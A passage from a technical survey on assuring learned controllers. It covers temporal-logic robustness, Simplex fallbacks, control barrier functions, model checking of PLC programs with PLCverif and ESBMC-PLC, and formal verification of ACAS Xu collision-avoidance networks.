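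A score of 0.6 means that no sensor error smaller than 0.6 °C could have hidden a violation. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves the general result behind this. If every sample shifts by at most ε, each margin in a formula like this one shifts by at most ε, and taking minima and maxima can't enlarge the shift. Combined with the transfer result of Qin and colleagues, this means that when a reference holds a temperature close to its limit, imitation can prove compliance only for controllers that match the reference almost exactly. Here the reference scores 0.1 and the two temperature traces differ by up to 0.8 °C, so closeness guarantees the learned controller a score of at least −0.7, which doesn't rule out a violation.

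The positive score does not prove that the coil is safe, because the formula, like the clause, covers only the air after the coil. A damper at 30 percent lets in more freezing air upstream of the coil than one at 15 percent. A sampled trace also does not show what happened between the samples.

This formula is also hard to monitor, because evaluating it at minute 0 requires the temperature at minute 15. *RTAMT* recommends operators that refer only to the present and the past. With these operators, the freeze requirement is that if a five-minute cold spell began between 10 and 15 minutes ago, the air must now be at 6 °C or above. A monitor can evaluate this version immediately, but it still detects a violation only once the air is too cold.

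### A limited departure from the reference's command

The reference can also run beside the learned controller and compute its own command at every step. The learned controller may command anything within a distance D of that value. This relation directly constrains only the command, so the engineer needs a model to work out its effect on the plant.

Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its setpoint, and suppose that each command u simply adds to it: x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). The reference commands −0.1x(k), so the error shrinks by a tenth at each step. The learned controller adds a deviation d(k) of at most 0.2 in either direction:

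x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + d(k)

If x is within 2 of zero, the next value is within 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2 of zero too, so x stays in that range. If x starts outside it, the initial error shrinks toward zero, and the deviations add at most 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. This holds for every sequence of deviations, so the engineer doesn't need to know anything about the neural network.

The guarantee depends on the factor 0.9, which the reference and the plant determine together. For a factor a between 0 and 1, the bound is D / (1 − a). At 0.99, the same deviations can push x as far as 20, and at 1, x can grow by 0.2 per step without limit. At 1.05, the loop is unstable, and even one small deviation grows by 5 percent at each step. An engineer who knows only that a lies between 0.9 and 0.98 has to reduce D from 0.2 to 0.04 to keep x within 2. A heating coil can realistically have this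 much uncertainty because its effect on the air varies with the water temperature and the airflow.

The reference must also compute its command from the measurements that result from the learned controller's actions. Recorded commands from a separate run don't correct for the learned controller's errors, so 50 deviations of 0.2 in the same direction put the room 10 degrees off.

Published sequences fit this simple model poorly. Many of their rules contain thresholds, and a small deviation near a threshold can have a large effect. If a damper is at 95.1 percent instead of 94.9, its zone may send one more request, and a 12 Pa trim of the duct pressure can become a 15 Pa rise. PI loops cause a different problem. If the learned controller keeps the room half a degree cooler to save heat, the loop's integral term keeps growing, and the permitted range for the valve moves up with it. Eventually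 the learned controller has to open the valve, which eliminates the saving. Applying the limit to the setpoint, where a lasting difference is allowed, and leaving the valve to the PI loop makes more sense.

### Handing control to a fallback

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents the Simplex architecture, which lets a plant run new, unverified software next to a simple, trusted controller, with a decision module that chooses between them. The architecture is meant for plants whose operators are afraid to change their software. In one of the paper's scenarios, a research department had found a way to improve a product's yield and quality. The line manager rejected it because the plant ran on several hundred lines of ladder logic whose author had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the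 process completely.

The decision depends on two sets of states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. An admissible state is recoverable if the fallback can start there and keep the plant within the recoverable set from then on. The two sets differ because of inertia.

Take a tank that overflows at 100 cm. With the inlet valve fully open, the level rises by 4 cm a minute, and the valve needs three minutes to close. The fallback's only action is to close it, and another 6 cm of water flows in while it does so. All levels up to 100 cm are admissible, but with the valve fully open, only levels up to 94 cm are recoverable. If v is the fraction by which the valve is open and h the level, closing takes 3v minutes at an average inflow of 2v cm per minute, so the recoverable states are those with

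h + 6v² ≤ 100

If the decision module checks the level once a minute, it has to predict whether the learned controller's command will take the level above 94 cm by the next check. Another minute with the valve open adds 4 cm, so the fallback must take over as soon as the level exceeds 90 cm. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a one-step test of this kind. If the plant starts in a recoverable state, each command that passes the test leads to another recoverable state, and when a command fails, the fallback keeps the plant recoverable. By induction, the tank never overflows, whatever the learned controller outputs.

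For a linear plant with a linear fallback, engineers can often compute the recoverable set. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) it is an ellipsoid of states with xᵀPx < 1, where the matrix P depends on the plant and the fallback's gains. The building sequences described so far come with thresholds and timers but no recoverable set, so an engineer would have to derive one for each air handler. An alternative is to check the fallback's effect while the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, describes one school that relies on proof that the fallback and the switch are safe, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback in advance and so needs this check. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that verify candidate command sequences at run time and use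 a stored safe profile if the check runs out of time. These designs need more computing time than a one-step test, but a one-step test becomes too cautious if the certificate behind it is restrictive.

Older practice can serve as a fallback, as in the Boeing 777. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes the aircraft's sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under Sha's rule, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope. The 747's laws therefore limit the states the normal controller may take the aircraft into, but do not dictate its commands. If the fallback can recover from only a small set of states, it has to take over often, which limits how much the normal controller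 can improve on it.

A fallback controller takes over the plant in the state the learned controller left it, and starts from whatever is in its own memory. Integral windup can make a good PI loop fail at this point. Suppose the loop opens a heating valve by 10 percentage points per degree of error, plus 1 point for every degree-minute of accumulated error. It runs in the background while a learned controller saves energy by holding a room one degree below the setpoint for two hours. By then the integral term has reached 120 points. When the loop takes over, it opens the valve fully, although 40 percent would be enough to keep the room at its setpoint. Even if the room were two degrees too warm from the moment the loop took over, the integral term would fall by only 2 points a minute, and the valve would take half an hour to return to 40 percent.

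Engineers can avoid this by setting the integral at the handover so that the loop starts from the valve's current position. But the learned controller set that position, which may be why the monitor tripped. While integrals have to be held or reset, timers have to run in the background before the handover. If the supply air has already been below 4.4 °C for four minutes and the freeze sequence starts its timer only at the handover, stage one begins after nine minutes instead of five. The recoverable set must cover both the physical state and the stored timer and integral values, and a sequence written to run without interruption gives no rule for either.

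Handing control back also needs a rule. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* requires a dwell time, a minimum period under the fallback, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system. A safe fallback may also be slow. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticize existing designs for either ignoring the deadline by which a fallback must correct the plant's course or restricting the size of the safe region.

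### Shields and barrier functions

Shields and control barrier functions are both safety filters, so the learned controller keeps running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of run-time protection that includes both shielding and switching. A basic shield is a table of the commands permitted in each state of a plant with finitely many states. To compute it, a program marks every state that violates a requirement, then repeatedly marks every state in which no command can reliably avoid the marked ones, until it finds no more. In each unmarked state, the shield permits only commands that can't lead to a marked state, and it replaces any other command the controller proposes. This suits requirements with modes and memory, such as those of the emergency-stop block, but a building with hundreds of temperatures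 has far too many states for a table.

For continuous quantities, engineers use a control barrier function, a function B of the state that is negative in every unsafe state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the condition that makes it a proof of safety. For a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, every state with B(x) ≥ 0 must satisfy

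∇B(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which B changes under the command u. The function α increases with B and is zero when B is zero. The inequality allows B to fall quickly while the plant is far from the limit, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the boundary, so if B starts at or above zero, it stays at or above zero.

For the tank, B = 100 − h − 6v² works, and it is positive or zero exactly in the recoverable states. Let w be the speed at which the valve opens, as a fraction of its travel per minute. It can't be below −1/3, since closing takes three minutes. B then changes at the rate −4v − 12vw. With α(B) = 0.5B and the valve fully open, the inequality becomes

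w ≤ B/24 − 1/3

At 80 cm, B is 14 and the valve may stay open. At 90 cm, B is 4 and the valve must close at half speed or faster. At 94 cm, B is zero and the valve must close at full speed. The filter applies the permitted command closest to the learned controller's proposal, so it intervenes earlier than a last-moment switch but changes the proposed command less. But if the valve needs four minutes to close, the level rises another 8 cm after reaching 94 cm, and the tank overflows even though every command satisfied the inequality.

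Researchers often train B as a neural network too, and then have to prove that it is valid. For a plant with six state variables, a grid with 100 points per dimension has about a trillion points to check. Henzinger and colleagues instead check only the region that the plant can reach in the next moments, while it is running and without access to the controller. This would suit a language-model controller behind a company's interface, if someone has a sound model of how fast the plant can move. Filters also have practical weaknesses, such as chattering, where the command jumps rapidly back and forth near a limit.

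### Whether assurance needs equivalence

Sha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Functionally redundant systems produce the same output from the same input, though they may use different algorithms. Analytically redundant systems "need not produce identical results", as long as both satisfy the requirements. For example, an oxygen mask is analytically redundant to an aircraft's pressurised cabin because both keep the passengers alive. On this view, a learned controller and its reference need only be analytically redundant.

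The proof for the tank supports them because it used the fallback, the valve's closing time and the one-step prediction, and assumed nothing about where the proposed commands came from. Sha's later paper gives the extreme case of a surgical patient who can press a button for more painkiller. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump as a whole must still be safe.

Abbas and colleagues give the best objection to the view that only the specification matters. Engineers can't always verify an implementation formally, parts of the specification exist only in plain language or in test suites, and much of a complex system's behaviour is never specified. A close copy of a trusted model also shares its unspecified characteristics, such as the absence of violent pressure swings, which no conventional sequence had to forbid.

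In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) measured how much an incomplete set of limits can miss. In a driving simulator, they injected faulty route commands that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted zones or used up the remaining budget. A Simplex-style baseline guarded against collisions and other local dangers, but it could not react to checkpoints because its constraints did not include them. Over 108 runs, it detected none of the doomed missions, and 44 percent of missions succeeded, the same as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted mission progress detected 59 percent of the doomed missions and raised the success rate to 73 percent.

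So a safety guarantee does not require the learned controller to be equivalent to its reference, but it covers only limits that somebody has written down and can measure. Imitating the reference gives some protection against forgotten requirements, but it gives up the improvement that was the reason for using a learned controller.

Exact equivalence is still necessary elsewhere in the system. Scott and colleagues found that Copilot's compiler had translated the sign function incorrectly, so that an input of zero gave 1 in the C program and 0 in the original monitor. An error like that in a monitor or a fallback invalidates the whole argument, because the engineer's proof is about a different program from the one running. If a contractor rewrites a Guideline 36 sequence in a manufacturer's language and an engineer computes the recoverable set from the original, the two versions have to match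 exactly, however much the neural network is allowed to differ from the reference.

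## Formal proofs about programmable logic controller programs

A fallback controller protects the plant only if its program is correct, and in factories and waterworks that program usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC). Engineers can prove many properties of such programs by model checking, in which software searches every possible behaviour of a program for one that breaks a requirement. Model checking can also prove that a PLC program keeps a learned controller within stated limits, whatever commands it sends.

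### From the scan cycle to a proof

A model checker treats the scan cycle as a transition system. If s is the stored state, i the inputs, which can take any values at each scan, and f the effect of running the program once, then

s(n+1) = f(s(n), i(n))

A requirement P is a statement that must be true at the end of every scan. Testing can't establish that P always holds for a program of realistic size. For example, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describes a safety program for magnet test benches with 2,000 lines of code and 240 true/false inputs, which allow about 10⁷² combinations in a single scan. Model checking this program took one to two minutes per assertion on average.

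Engineers can state requirements without learning temporal logic. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) describes CERN's tool of the same name, which provides plain-language sentences with blanks to fill in. One requires that whenever α is true at the end of a cycle, β is true at the end of the same cycle, and the engineer replaces α and β with expressions over the program's variables. Engineers can also write assertions as special comments in the code. ESBMC-PLC, a newer tool from the University of Manchester and the Federal University of Amazonas, supports five kinds of property: a condition always holds, a condition never holds, at most one of several outputs is on, the program can reach a condition, and a response follows a trigger within a given time.

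The simplest search is bounded model checking. The tool writes out k scans as one large formula and uses a solver to look for input values that make P false in any of them. If the solver finds such values, they form a counterexample, a complete trace that leads to the violation. If there are none, the program is safe for k scans but could still fail in the next one.

k-induction can prove a requirement for every future scan. The base case is a bounded check of the first k scans after start-up. The inductive step considers states in sequence, starting from any state at all, and shows that if P holds in k of them, it holds in the next:

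P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ) ⇒ P(sₖ₊₁)

This step can fail for a correct program because the solver may start from a state the program never reaches. Suppose two redundant channels each pass the same input through two memory cells, and their outputs must agree. With k = 1, the solver can start with equal outputs but different values in the first cells, and the outputs then differ one scan later. With k = 2, the outputs must agree for two consecutive scans, which excludes that starting state, and the proof succeeds.

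A counterexample doesn't show whether the program or the requirement is wrong. In their October 2026 paper on ESBMC-PLC, Dantas and colleagues check a stairwell-light program that comes with a commercial PLC board. A motion sensor turns the light on for 20 seconds, and push buttons toggle it. An engineer might require that the light is on only if the sensor detects motion or the toggle is on. The tool refutes this with a two-scan counterexample in which the sensor goes off and the light stays on. Here the requirement is wrong, because the timer is meant to keep the light on after the sensor goes off.

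But the trace also contains a real fault. Both buttons are pressed in the first scan, yet the toggle is still off when the scan ends. A button press sets the toggle, but the next coil reads the new value and clears it within the same scan, so the buttons can never turn on the light.

### PLCverif and a radiation access system

CERN introduced PLCverif internally in 2019 and released it as open source in 2020. It translates Siemens PLC code into a mathematical model, removes the parts that can't affect the requirement being checked, and passes the rest to an external model checker. The main obstacle is numeric variables, because a single 16-bit input has 65,536 possible values and each additional input multiplies the number of states. In 2022, some CERN projects were still too large to check as a whole.

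The most substantial published case is the Personnel Access System at FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction at the GSI research centre in Germany. The system keeps people out of areas with beams and radiation, but lets them work in some areas while the beam runs in others. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's PLC program has too many configurations to test exhaustively. GSI engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it, a separation that functional-safety standards recommend.

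The program uses Siemens functions whose code the manufacturer hides. One of them, FDBACK, compares a command with a feedback signal and raises an error if the two stay inconsistent for too long. The verification team ran it in a simulator, recorded its behaviour in six tables of 25 cycles each, and wrote about 100 lines of code to replace it. They then proved that the replacement reproduced the tables. The proof about the access system therefore depends on these 150 cycles and the manufacturer's documentation. If the real FDBACK behaves differently from the replacement in a situation missing from the tables, the proof doesn't cover that behaviour.

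By the end, the program agreed fully with the formal requirements. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe this was the first time one organisation had entrusted another with verifying a complete, safety-critical PLC project. They don't report how many faults were found, but they classify the discrepancies from CERN's various verification projects. The most common type was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the safety engineers wanted but the written text didn't fully specify it. For example, a diagram might allow a machine to go from manual mode to automatic or forced mode without specifying which takes priority if both requests arrive in the same scan. The program always ends up in one of them, because the line that runs last sets the mode. *Working Together for Safer Systems*, an earlier account of the collaboration by Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, adds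 that the genuine bugs often came from changed priorities.

If engineers who want to use a PLC program as a reference extract requirements from the written specification alone, a learned controller can pass every check and still get the priorities wrong. A good way to find the gaps is to first try to prove that the existing program meets those requirements, because someone must then decide what the plant should do in each unexpected counterexample.

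### The ESBMC-PLC tools

PLCverif doesn't read standard ladder diagrams, but the ESBMC-PLC tools do. In June 2026, Dantas and colleagues summarised the results of the first version, which checked 61 properties across 13 programs and found 8 bugs. The checks took under 60 milliseconds. Six of the programs were variants known to be unsafe, so these results show that the tool can detect faults but not how common faults are in practice.

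ESBMC-PLC+, the version presented in that paper, added Structured Text as well as timers and counters in graphical diagrams, and the group tested it on 18 programs. They also compared its speed with nuXmv, one of the model checkers behind PLCverif. These are the times for the safe variants:

| Program | Integer timer variables | ESBMC-PLC+ | nuXmv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0 | 0.051 s | 0.040 s |
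| Bottle filling | 2 | 0.042 s | 85.7 s |
| Elevator | 2 | 0.185 s | 86.0 s |
| Traffic light | 8 | 0.187 s | no result after 120 s |

The paper's main example of a newly found fault is less convincing. The program runs motor A, waits for a timer, then stops motor A and starts motor B. The first property is that the two motors never run together, which ESBMC-PLC+ proves. The second is that motor B never runs while motor A is off. The tool finds a violation of this property in 118 milliseconds, which the paper calls a real safety defect. But together, the two properties forbid motor B from ever running. Any program that runs motor B as intended will violate one of them, so the fault is in the requirements.

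The October evaluation was much larger, with 241 program variants, and the median check took 0.031 seconds. ESBMC-PLC proved 127 variants safe and found violations in 90. It rejected 17 because they contained constructs it doesn't support. It reported the remaining seven safe, but a second run found an arithmetic overflow in each. The group also converted 207 variants into Siemens code, and PLCverif gave the same verdict on every one. This is good evidence that ESBMC-PLC's verdicts are right on programs like these. However, the group wrote 217 of the 241 variants itself, and only 13 of the 127 safety proofs involve a timer or counter.

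The June paper called ESBMC-PLC+'s guarantees strictly stronger than PLCverif's, but the October results contradict this for requirements that depend on history. Since a repair that fixed a wrong verdict, ESBMC's inductive step proves only requirements that a single scan preserves from any state. It can't prove the two-channel example above, although textbook k-induction can. No k is large enough to prove that two counters reach their limit together, because the solver can start with unequal counts and let any number of scans pass without a pulse. PLCverif proved both kinds of program safe, in 1 and 16 seconds, using a model checker that computes which states the program can reach.

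### A learned supervisor as an arbitrary input

Suppose a neural network or a language model decides when to fill a tank and sends its decision to a PLC as a true/false request. The engineer declares the request as an input, and the model checker considers every possible sequence of requests. As with the Simplex architecture, the proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it also covers later versions of the network and requests from an attacker who has taken control of it.

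Let the PLC run the pump only if there is a request and the level is not high:

pump = request ∧ ¬high

The requirement is that the pump is never on while the level is high, written ¬(pump ∧ high). The two inputs have four combinations, and the pump runs in only one of them, when there is a request and the level is not high. Whether the pump runs doesn't depend on the previous state, so the requirement holds after every scan, for every sequence of requests.

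This works only if the request is the supervisor's sole influence on the program. If the supervisor can also write to the PLC's memory, the engineer has to treat every variable it can change as an arbitrary input too. ESBMC-PLC does this for variables that another task or the environment may write, unless the user asserts that the program owns them. If that assertion is wrong, the proof doesn't cover the real system. When the tool models timers in milliseconds, it rejects timer settings that an input can change, so it can't verify a program whose delays the supervisor adjusts.

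Engineers sometimes restrict inputs on purpose to rule out false counterexamples. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe false counterexamples that arise when a signal passed between two parts of a program can take only certain values. Stating that restriction as an assumption removes them. For a learned supervisor, an assumption such as "it never requests the pump twice within a minute" would undermine the proof, because nobody has proved the assumption. If the plant needs such a limit, the PLC program should enforce it.

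The proof is about the variables "pump" and "high", and water keeps moving after the variables change. Suppose the tank fills at 2 litres per second. When the pump command drops, a valve closes the supply line, which takes 3 seconds. The level may reach the switch just after the PLC has read its inputs, so up to one scan of 0.1 seconds passes before the program reacts. If water flows at the full rate until the valve is shut, the amount that still enters is

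2 l/s × (0.1 s + 3 s) = 6.2 litres

In a tank with a floor area of half a square metre, this raises the level by 1.24 cm, so the switch must be at least that far below the rim. The calculation assumes the program finishes almost as soon as it has read its inputs. If it takes the whole scan to produce its outputs, the delay doubles and the limit becomes 6.4 litres.

The flow, the closing time and the tank's dimensions come from a plant model, not from the PLC program. The recoverable set for the tank in the previous section relied on a similar model. The proof also treats the level switch as an arbitrary input. If the switch sticks at "not high", the pump can run until the tank overflows, even though the requirement still holds at every scan.

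### Requirements nobody wrote

The interlock also permits some bad behaviour at low levels. A supervisor that alternates its request at every scan starts the pump five times a second, which could destroy the motor. A supervisor that never requests water lets the tank run dry. Neither violates the requirement, which covers only the high level.

In *K-ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) measured how much of a program's behaviour its stated properties cover. They made small changes to two benchmark programs, such as reversing a contact or removing a condition from a rung. Of 60 changed programs, 40 behaved differently from the original, but the properties supplied with the benchmarks caught only 11 of these, or 27 percent. In a second set of programs, where the group had designed each property to observe the construct under test, the properties caught 32 of 73 changes in behaviour, or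 44 percent.

These figures show how much a learned controller could differ from a PLC program while satisfying all of that program's stated properties. They are not rates of missed hazards, because many of the missed changes may be harmless, since some affect only internal variables.

### Errors in the verifier

A model checker first translates the ladder diagram into its own language, and this translation can introduce errors, as Copilot's compiler did with the sign function. K-ESBMC, an executable definition of ladder diagrams, runs a program scan by scan and can expose such errors. Before relying on it, the group compared its timers and counters with the code that OpenPLC, an open-source PLC system, executes. The comparison showed that timers in an early version of K-ESBMC fired one scan too soon.

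K-ESBMC agreed with ESBMC on 10 of 13 programs. The other three all involved timers, and in each case OpenPLC's behaviour supported K-ESBMC. In one of them, the stairwell light, ESBMC's translation skipped the timer, so the light never came on in the model and ESBMC certified the property that its October version refutes. The error was harmless here because the property was a poor one, but skipping a timer could also make ESBMC miss a pump that runs too long.

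The other two were variants of a traffic light, where ESBMC made the opposite mistake. It let the timer outputs take any value and reported that both directions could have a green light at once. This can't happen because the real timers run one after another.

These errors also weaken the speed comparison from June. If ESBMC-PLC+ left the timers unconstrained there too, it had less to compute than nuXmv, which had to track their values. The June paper also counts as a success a violation that ESBMC-PLC+ found in the unsafe traffic light program in 14 milliseconds. K-ESBMC found no violation in the unsafe traffic light program it checked, so the earlier result may have been a false alarm.

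By October, the group had added a check that compares one scan of ESBMC-PLC's translation of each program with one scan of the C code from MATIEC, the compiler OpenPLC uses. Of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub repositories, ESBMC-PLC accepted 115. The check could run on 104 of these, and all matched. The check covers only a single scan with timers at their initial values, so it can't detect errors that build up over several scans. It would also miss any mistake that MATIEC and ESBMC-PLC share.

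### The program on the actual board

A correct proof about a correctly translated program may still not hold on the hardware. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the example of a tank alarm that should sound at 80 percent. The sensor produces a reading from 0 to 1,023, and the program multiplies it by 100 before converting it to a percentage. With 32-bit integers, ESBMC proves that the alarm always sounds at high levels. But many Arduino boards use 16-bit integers, which go no higher than 32,767. At a reading of 898, when the tank is about 88 percent full, the product should be 89,800. Instead it wraps around to 24,264, so the program calculates a level of 23 percent and the alarm stays silent.

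Changing the model checker's word size doesn't fully solve this. When the group checked 123 third-party programs for 16-bit overflow, ESBMC reported 54 as unsafe, and all 54 were false alarms. A typical program subtracted 5 from an input, and the solver used an input of −32,764, which the sensor hardware can't produce. After the group limited inputs to between 0 and 1,023, all the false alarms disappeared, but ESBMC still proved only 32 programs free of overflow and reached no verdict on the other 91. The group found no real overflow in the 123 programs and didn't run them on physical boards.

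The excluded values matter again for a learned supervisor, because a neural network that writes a 16-bit setpoint over a data connection can send −32,764 even though a sensor can't. Subtracting 5 from that value on a 16-bit board gives +32,767, so a request for an absurdly low setpoint becomes one for the highest possible. The engineer should therefore restrict the sensor readings in the proof but leave the supervisor's requests unrestricted, and have the PLC program limit each request to a sensible range before using it in arithmetic.

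## Formal proofs about neural networks trained to copy collision-avoidance tables

The PLC proofs hold for any neural network, because the PLC program checks each request before it reaches the pump. Collision avoidance has no equally simple interlock. Whether a left turn is safe depends on the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft, and a wrong turn can cause a collision that flying straight would have avoided. Researchers who wanted a neural network to choose the turns therefore had to prove properties of the network itself. Their reference was unusually complete, with tables covering hundreds of millions of encounter states.

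### Where the tables come from

Large airliners carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system built from if-then rules. Its successor is ACAS X, a family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the developers of ACAS X wrote down a decision problem and had a computer solve it, rather than writing the rules by hand.

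The problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities and costs. In ACAS Xu's horizontal logic, a state has seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The actions are five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are at 1.5° per second and strong turns at 3° per second. The probabilities cover random manoeuvres by the intruder and delays in the pilot's response. A collision has a large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one.

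The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards in time. For each state s and advisory a, it computes the expected total cost

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the next state is s′, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. The tables store Q for every state on a grid, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest Q.

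Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a turn advisory a penalty of 10. If the chance of a collision is 1 percent after a turn and 3 percent without one, the expected penalty is 10 + 10 = 20 for turning and 30 for continuing, so the system advises a turn. If the chance without a turn is only 1.5 percent, the expected penalty for continuing falls to 15, and the system lets the aircraft continue even though a collision is more likely than after a turn. The tables therefore encode the best compromise under a reward rather than a requirement that the aircraft never collide. In a simplified vertical example, Katz, Moss and colleagues describe states where a collision is imminent but the best action is no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. A correctly computed table would therefore violate the requirement "always alert before a collision".

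RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) has 1,935 pages in two volumes, and the second volume describes the algorithms. The European counterpart, EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II*, covers both the module that tracks other aircraft and the module that chooses the advisory. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, the ACAS X standards set the required performance and the tests, and prescribe the logic in the programming language Julia. A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to interpret English sentences, unlike a programmer implementing Guideline 36.

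### Forty-five small networks

The ACAS Xu table that researchers first tried to compress needed more than 2 GB of memory, too much for typical certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to estimate the table's values, using an asymmetric error penalty that helped preserve the ranking of the advisories. This cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

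The well-known version has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and outputs five scores. Six layers of 50 nodes connect the inputs to the outputs. Each node computes a weighted sum x of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, x), a function called a ReLU.

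*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) developed a method for proving properties of these networks. A ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU were known, the network would be a set of linear equations, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, could decide whether any input violates a property. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

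Reluplex avoids most case splits by postponing them. It searches for an input that violates the property, at first allowing ReLU outputs that don't match their inputs. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into a ReLU's two possible cases only after repairing that ReLU five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. If no case contains a violating input, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those between the table's grid points. However, the program used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.

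### Ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues derived their ten properties from maps of the intended advisories around the aircraft. They wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, that no region of the map contains stray advisories, and that strong turns don't appear when the aircraft are far apart vertically. Nine years later, in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the same properties on the five tables themselves, one for each previous advisory.

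| Property | Networks, 2017 | Tables, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 of 45; no result for 4 | Fails on 3 of 5 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Fails for 35 of 36 | Fails on 3 of 5 |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder close ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 | Hold on all 5 |
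| 5. With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | Fails on 2 of 5 |
| 6 and 10. With a distant intruder, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved for one network each | Hold on all 5 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | No result for the one network tested | Fails on 2 of 5 |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Fails for the one network tested | Holds on the one table it applies to |
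| 9. A nearby intruder changes "weak right" to "strong left" | Proved for the one network tested | Holds on all 5 |

Property 8 gave the most useful counterexample. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advisory was inconsistent with the lookup table, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues planned to retrain the network. The 2026 check supports their view that the network was at fault, since the table satisfies the property. Property 2 failed for almost every network, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the requirement, as with many PLC counterexamples.

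Boniol and colleagues conclude that some properties proved for the networks are false of the reference, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Properties 5 and 7 hold in the case for which the 2017 study stated them, and fail only after previous advisories that the study left out. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the 2026 check used a representation that stores only the final advisories, so it must have tested reworded versions. The failures do show that an engineer can't assume a property that sounds sensible for one previous advisory holds for the others.

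### How a network can pass and still collide

Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, which itself flies at 980 feet per second or more. The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second. They close at about 1,940 feet per second, so the encounter is over within

1,800 / 1,940 ≈ 0.93 seconds

A strong turn of 3° per second is 0.052 radians per second. At 980 feet per second, it moves the aircraft sideways by

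½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet

A near mid-air collision is an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, a network can satisfy property 3 and the near collision will still happen, because the required turn comes far too late.

The advisories can also cancel out over time. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy property 3 at each step, even though the aircraft would hardly leave its course. Input-output properties like these constrain a single run of the network, but safety depends on a long series of runs, in which each turn changes the next input and each advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next.

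Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They assumed the most favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They divided all the near-collision states into 1,267,200 cells and worked backwards from each one. For every advisory that could have come last, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They rounded those states to a grid, ran the network on each grid value, and kept only the states in which it would have issued that advisory. They then repeated the process, going back another second each time. If no states remained, no encounter could end in that cell. If the remaining states reached 60,760 feet, the distance at which the system becomes active, they had found a collision course.

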